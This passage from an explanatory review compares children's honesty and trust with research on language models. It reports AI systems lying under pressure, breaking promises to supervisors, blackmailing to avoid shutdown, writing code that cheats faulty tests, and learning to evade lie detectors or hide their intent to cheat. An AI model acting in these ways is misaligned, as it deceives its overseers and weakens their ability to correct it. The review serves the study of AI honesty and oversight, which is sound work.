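| MMLU-Pro, honest | 71.1% | 73.3% | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| GPQA, honest | 70.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 82.5% |

The smaller model scored higher in five of the eight comparisons. The two tests had only 90 and 40 questions, so its largest lead, 90.0% to 81.1%, is a difference of eight questions. The larger model scored 92.2% on the same test when it also wrote profiles. The result is good evidence for using a record, but not for replacing large models with small ones.

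Training used 810 labelled questions for MMLU-Pro and 358 for GPQA, and the extra reward also required knowing which peer was reliable. But the small model scored 90.0% on the deceptive MMLU-Pro test before this training, just by following the two steps. On the deceptive GPQA test, training raised the model's score from 57.5% to 70.0%. So the labels helped mainly where judging the peers was hard for the model.

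This method comes closest to the two-informant experiment. The learner has to work out who was right on questions it can answer, then decide whom to believe on one it may not be able to answer. Both depend on the learner knowing enough to judge the earlier answers. A child who didn't know what a spoon was would have trouble telling which woman to trust. When the trained 4-billion-parameter model could read the peers' reasoning on the new question, it named the reliable peer 99% of the time on MMLU-Pro but only 50% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. The deceptive peers were also as easy to tell from the reliable one as informants can be. Three-year-olds can tell whom to trust when one woman is always right and the other always wrong, but not when both make some mistakes.

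### Weighting documents by agreement

Many systems search a collection of documents and give the most relevant ones to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Relevance is not evidence of accuracy, and a malicious author can easily write a false page that matches a likely question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that also estimates each source's reliability, without any labels.

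The system asks 200 checking questions and gets a separate answer from each source's documents. It then estimates the correct answers and the sources' reliability together, starting from a simple majority, much like Dawid and Skene's method. For a user's question, it takes a weighted vote among the four most reliable sources with relevant documents.

Hwang and colleagues tested this with nine artificial sources. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, and each had documents on about 60% of the questions.

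| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Simple majority | Weighted by reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% |

With two good sources and seven bad ones, the system did as well as one that knew every source's true reliability. It could identify the good sources by their agreement because each bad source picked at random from nine wrong answers. When two good sources both answered a question, they agreed about 81% of the time, whereas two bad ones agreed only about 10%.

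The method also gave reasonable estimates for real people. It checked claims using Google News and estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, compared with 16.5% according to fact-checkers. For a social media account that posted breaking news, the figures were 66% and 74%. Some of the news pages may have repeated the fact-checkers' verdicts, which would make the task easier.

Preschoolers also treat agreement as a sign of knowledge, and they kept preferring a woman from the majority after the rest of the majority had left. The resemblance is otherwise weak, because the children mostly followed the majority, while the system uses hundreds of answers to work out when to go against it.

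### Sources that share their mistakes

This method would fail if the bad sources copied one another. If all seven gave the same wrong answer whenever they were wrong, they would agree with one another about 82% of the time, slightly more than the good sources do, so the system would rate them as the reliable ones. Hwang and colleagues generated every source independently, so their experiments don't test this.

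Language models used as sources often share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) shows mathematically that when voters share errors, the error rate of a majority vote can't fall below a certain level, however many voters are added.

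One remedy is to count a group of related sources as a single vote. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) tested this with 13 agents built on five underlying models. An agent's vote counted for less if many others shared its underlying model or usually gave the same answers. On 10,000 exam questions, this raised accuracy from 67.4% for a simple majority to 70.7%. It worked because the largest group, six agents based on one Llama model, was also the least accurate.

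When the largest group was the most accurate, the same remedy made the results worse. Berti-Equille tried 2,852 combinations of agents and found no way to tell the two situations apart without labels. But on three of the four benchmarks, choosing the agent that scored best on just 20 labelled questions was more accurate than every voting method tested. So few questions can be enough when agents differ this much, because an agent that is right 80% of the time will typically get 16 of the 20 right, while one that is right 45% of the time will get nine.

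The nine-year-olds in Levush's study made a similar adjustment when they trusted aliens from different schools more than aliens from the same school. The method resembles theirs when it uses information about which agents share a model, because a shared model is a reason to expect shared errors. It resembles theirs less when it discounts agents just for agreeing, since they may agree because they are right.

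A source can also share the mistakes of the model that is judging it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, among sources with the same error rate, the most harmful is one whose errors match the receiving model's own. This is a particular problem for Epistemic Context Learning, where the model grades its peers using its own knowledge, so a peer with all the same misconceptions would appear to have a perfect record.

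### Topics and reputations

Hwang and colleagues' system gives each source a single score. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) contrasts this with learning which source to believe on which kind of question. Suppose a news site is right 95% of the time about politics and 55% about health, and four fifths of the questions used to check it are about politics. Its score will be 87%, which is far too high for its health pages. Preschoolers avoided a similar mistake when they trusted the dog expert about dogs but not about artefacts.

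Separate scores for each topic would solve this, but they need more data. Dividing 200 checking questions among ten topics leaves 20 for each, and the typical error in a score could rise from about 3.5 percentage points to 11.

A system can skip the estimation and rely on reputation instead. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies a document's relevance by a fixed weight for its type of source. If, for illustration, medical journals had a weight of 0.9 and forums 0.5, a journal article with a relevance of 0.5 would score 0.45 and rank above a forum post with a relevance of 0.8, which would score 0.40. On a collection of 120 health documents, the paper's method raised the share of suitable documents among the top five results from 48% to 72%.

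The method needs no labelled claims, only someone to set the weights. However, the system could easily recognise the bad sources in this test by their type. With fixed weights, it can't detect a careless journal or a careful forum, and Hwang and colleagues object that many sources have no clear reputation. Preschoolers also begin by trusting adults over other children, but they change their minds if the adult names things wrongly, whereas these weights never change.

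### Sources that earn trust in order to abuse it

A source may be accurate for a long time so that people believe it when it finally lies. Zhou and colleagues' role-switching test shows how well this could work. When the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the others were right, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on MMLU-Pro with answers only fell from 97.8% to 66.7%. When it could write its profile in any form, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 46.7%. The drop proves, as Zhou and colleagues say, that the models used their profiles, but it also shows what an attacker could gain by building a good record. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell only from 87.8% to 78.9%, probably because it relied more on its own judgement of the answers.

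Reliability scores also change slowly. A source that was right on 190 of 200 questions and then lies ten times in a row still has a score of about 90%. Hwang and colleagues mention that a reliable source whose account is hacked could suddenly spread a lot of false information before the next update. Giving recent claims more weight would help against a series of lies, but not against a single lie on the most important question.

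Most of the five- and seven-year-olds in the puppet game withdrew their trust after one false hint, and some distrusted a rival from the start. Neither the reliability scores nor the peer profiles estimate what a source stands to gain. Bengio and colleagues' design could include such an estimate, since a motive can be part of the explanation for why someone said something.

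## Training a language model to be honest from few examples

A model that weighs its sources well can still misreport what it concludes from them. Developers can label only a tiny share of a model's answers as honest or dishonest, so they need training on those few to affect a very large number of others.

### Honesty and accuracy

A language model is accurate if what it represents as true is true, and honest if it states what it represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that measures the two separately. Its 1,500 examples concern checkable facts, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). According to Scale Labs, which runs the test's leaderboard, about a fifth of the examples concern facts that many texts document.

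The researchers give the model a "pressure prompt", in which a false statement would serve some purpose, such as improving a grant proposal or a press statement. They then ask it neutrally about the same fact three times and, if the answers agree, treat that answer as the model's belief. A second model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims.

Suppose the poverty rate was 11.4%. A model that gives 15% as its neutral answer and repeats that figure under pressure is inaccurate but honest. If a model's neutral answer is 11.4% but it writes 4% in a press statement, its neutral answer is accurate and the statement is a lie.

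Leading models of early 2025 lied in many of these examples, from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Several generations of models have replaced them, so these rates are a poor guide to current ones. The relationship between size and honesty may last longer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing tended to be more accurate but less honest (rank correlations of 0.87 and −0.60). Developers also changed the later stages of training as models grew, so this doesn't prove that size makes models dishonest, but greater knowledge clearly didn't make them honest. An online summary of *The MASK Benchmark* reports that instructing models to always be honest improved their honesty by about 12%, but they still often lied.

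Ren and colleagues wrote the test's prompts to elicit lies, so the rates don't show how often models lie in ordinary use. Evading the question doesn't count as lying, so a model that never answered would get a perfect honesty score. The test also can't detect a lie if the model gives the same false answer with and without pressure, because that answer counts as the model's belief.

### Pleasing the grader

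Developers train most models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a grader (a person or a program) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can reward only what it can observe. Suppose a model completes 60% of its tasks when it tries honestly, but the grader accepts a convincing false report of success 80% of the time. Training will then unintentionally favour the false report.

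Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems' write-ups that convinced reviewers the systems had done work they hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that kind of cheating.

A model might also learn a more general strategy than a few tricks, such as working out what the grader wants and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves honestly as long as it expects the grader to reward honesty. A child who confesses to peeking only because George Washington's father was pleased with George in the story is hard to detect for the same reason.

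Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. A second copy got documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents covered only what each party wanted, not how AI systems behave, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. (The researchers didn't simply state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise this as a test.)

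Each copy then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool, which it needed for its coding task. The models came from two points in a version of OpenAI's o3 training that focused on capabilities and left out safety. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Point in training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
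| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw these documents. Once it believed that the grader wanted honesty, it kept its promise in nine cases out of ten. Anyone who tested it then would have thought it fairly trustworthy. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when the models had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator.

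The models' growing preference was specifically for the grader. When the invented documents set users against OpenAI's leadership on coding style, the models' preference between them changed little during training, which is evidence that the late model wasn't just better at absorbing documents. The preference for the grader didn't grow equally on every task, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. The results also don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which did have safety training.

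### Which examples carry over

If a model learns only that honesty earns a reward in certain situations, it may not be honest in others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared how far different kinds of training carry over to new situations. Their main tests put Anthropic's model Claude in fictional situations where it could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. These tests are only indirect evidence about honesty, because they measure good conduct in general and a model can blackmail someone without lying.

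The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of fine-tuning.

| Training examples | Size | Misbehaved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the AI resists the temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More of these cases with explanations | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

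Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting nearly the same temptation as in the test had surprisingly little effect. The same kind of example worked much better when the answers gave good reasons. Conversations in which the AI only advised users about their dilemmas worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, with a twenty-eighth of the text. The advice reduced misbehaviour by about 7 percentage points per million tokens, compared with 0.25 for the largest set.

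The small set of advice examples worked only because each example was good. Claude had drafted the answers and then rewritten each one to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no training. The set was also small only by the standards of machine learning. Its 3 million tokens are roughly two million words, while a child can hear the George Washington story in a few minutes.

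The model trained on advice did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour, while training on test-like cases brought no such improvement. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on test-like cases. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't trained on those cases.

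Good scores on a known test are now easy to get. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models against ten kinds of failure without human help and improved the scores on the target benchmarks for all ten. A developer therefore has to test a model in situations that don't resemble its training to find out whether it has become more honest.

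Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers think that a model in an unfamiliar situation relies on the text about AIs in its training data, much of which is science fiction where AIs behave badly. In line with this, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI another name.

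Other researchers are less optimistic. Writing for another Anthropic team, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before its final training. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, the choice of documents made no substantial difference.

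The results may disagree partly because the models were trained differently after training on the documents. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived reinforcement learning, but they used tasks that reward harmless behaviour, which would reinforce those improvements. OpenAI's training in reasoning presumably rewarded correct answers more than good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training encouraged cheating. A useful test would be to train one copy of a model on the advice and another without it, train both further with a grader that is easy to fool, and then measure reward-seeking as Højmark and colleagues did.

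### Rewarding an admission

A developer who can't prevent cheating could at least try to make the model report it. After each answer, the model would write a separate report on whether it had broken any rules. A judge would score the report only on whether it was true, and an admission would never lower the answer's score. This method applies the idea from the earlier calculation for children, in which a child who has done something wrong is never better off lying if confessing does her no harm.

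It still depends on what the judge can find out. Suppose the report earns a point if it matches the judge's own conclusion. Without help, the judge notices a model's cheating with probability *q*. If the report points the cheating out, the judge can confirm it with probability *c*. A model that has cheated earns 1 − *q* on average by denying it and *c* by admitting it, so admitting pays when

*c* > 1 − *q*

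If the judge notices 30% of cheating, the model should admit it only if the judge can confirm more than 70% of true admissions. The judge can probably confirm that a model tampered with a test, because anyone can find the tampering once they know where to look. It is less likely to be able to confirm that a model falsely claimed to have considered an argument carefully. The method also doesn't reduce the reward for cheating, so a model could learn to cheat and then admit it, though that would still be better for the user than hiding it.

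### Training against a lie detector

Lie detectors for language models are usually small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests what happens when a detector helps decide which answers to reward. Each of its 65,000 examples has a question with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, a chief financial officer asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant either reports or denies that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

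This method needs few labels. The detector learned from 5% of the examples, about 3,250, and then helped label the rest. To represent raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them, Cundy and Gleave assigned 2 points to a lie that the detector missed, 1 to the truth and −1 to a lie that it caught. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a lie earns on average

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*

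This exceeds the reward for a truthful answer only if *t* is below one third. A model that couldn't choose which lies to tell should therefore become honest even if the detector catches only half its lies. The table shows the results for three cases.

| How the model learned | Lies the detector caught in the original examples | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| By trying out its own answers | 95% | 8% |
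| By trying out its own answers | 57% | 93% |
| From ready-made pairs of answers | 82% | 15% |

Models that tried out their own answers became overwhelmingly deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, a threshold roughly twice as high as the one in the simple calculation. These models had found wordings that the detector missed, so its ability to catch the original lies no longer mattered. Models that learned from ready-made pairs had less chance to find such wordings, and they deceived less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors.

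The result also depended on how strongly training penalised the model for drifting from its starting point. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected deception in about 90% of answers, and a strong one reduced deception almost to zero. With the weakest penalty, the answers became formulaic, always beginning with a note of caution and the words "Initial reports suggest".

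Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, and a second detector that plays no part in training. Their largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and they expect larger models to need fewer undetected lies to learn to evade the detector. The second detector may also become more important as models reason more without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more.

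### Copying a teammate's cheat

Even a model that behaves well alone may not behave well when it works with other models. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could report the fault or, against its instructions, write code that cheated to pass the test. In many experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. The table combines results from several experiments.

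| What the agent had seen | Cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had in nearly every case rejected | 34% |

Vaid suggests two reasons. First, an accepted cheat looks like permission. When single agents read one sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in a group with an empty record and no such sentence. Second, a cheat shows how to pass a test that honest code fails, whether the cheat was accepted or rejected, which would explain why rejection gave only partial protection.

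Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The models' parameters never changed, so the effect depended mostly on what was still in the conversation. The effect could become permanent if a developer later trained a model on the accepted work.

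Warnings from honest agents helped if they came before anyone had accepted the cheat. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when no one warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks its training may partly explain this, but tested only one Anthropic model and mentions another study in which an earlier Claude copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

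School-age children also lied more after an adult had lied to them, but they may have felt less obliged to be honest with that adult. That explanation doesn't apply to the agents, because nobody had wronged them.

### Do honest stories work in the same way?

Stories about honest characters led more children to confess, and stories about well-behaved AIs made Claude behave better. In both cases, the stories showed a character behaving well, and no one corrected the learner's own behavior.

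The stories may work for quite different reasons in children and in Claude. Praise seems to have mattered for the children, since the version in which George lies and his father punishes him didn't clearly work. A child wants to please the adult in front of her and may have to face that adult again. Kutasov and colleagues emphasise the character's reasons and state of mind, and think the stories change the model's predictions of how an AI will act. The children also answered a question much like George's within minutes of hearing the story, while Claude faced situations that its stories didn't mention.

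Researchers could test children and language models with four versions of a story in which a character admits a mistake. The versions would differ in whether the character is praised and whether the character explains why honesty matters. Each child, after peeking at a toy, would hear one version, and each copy of a model would train on many stories of one type. Researchers would then test whether each learner admits a mistake and whether it is honest when the truth is unwelcome, such as when a child gets a disappointing present or a user shows the model a bad poem. If praise works by showing learners what others want to hear, it should increase admissions but not honesty about the present or the poem. If the reasons matter, they should improve both.

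### Does punishment lead to better lies?

Children at the harshly punitive West African school lied more often and more skilfully, and models trained with a weak lie detector learned to evade it. Vaid also describes work by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025), who penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. In all three cases the penalty depended on being caught, so the children and models could avoid it either by being honest or by hiding their dishonesty better.

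A model doesn't need to fear punishment for this to happen. Training simply makes the answers that escaped detection more likely, and it can try many thousands of them against a detector that never changes. A child has far fewer attempts, and her parents learn from them too. She also has a reputation to lose. In the earlier calculation, lying about a misdeed pays if the chance of being caught is below *m*/(*m* + *l*), where *m* is the punishment for the misdeed and *l* the extra punishment for the lie. If being caught also means that people will believe her less in future, at a cost of *r*, the threshold falls to

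*m*/(*m* + *l* + *r*)

If the two punishments are equal and losing the adult's trust is twice as bad for her as either one, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%. A model whose answers are all scored separately does not face this loss.

Training could give a language model a lasting reputation. In one version, a judge who caught the model lying would demand proof of its claims for the rest of a long conversation. In another, each lie would bring an immediate penalty of the same total size. Children could play a mild version of the game for stickers, either with one adult throughout or with a new adult in every round. If a lasting reputation encourages honesty, children and the model should both lie less when the same adult or judge continues. A model that has only learned to evade detection would lie more skillfully, but just as often in both versions.

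### Does understanding lies lead to telling them?

Three-year-olds who learned about beliefs began to deceive, which they hadn't known how to do before. A large language model, by contrast, has been trained on many descriptions of lies before any honesty training begins, and the models in the MASK test acknowledged that they had lied. So honesty training mostly affects whether a model uses its existing ability to deceive. Understanding lies did not give either the children or the models a reason to be honest.

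Researchers could test the comparison directly by repeating the children's experiment with models. They would fine-tune one copy of a model on explanations of what people know, want and wrongly believe, and another on explanations of physical events. Neither set would mention honesty. Both copies would then take the MASK test and play a hiding game in which they could win by misleading an opponent. A large model would probably lie equally often after either kind of training, because it would learn little from the explanations. A small model that can't yet predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate would be a better comparison to a three-year-old.
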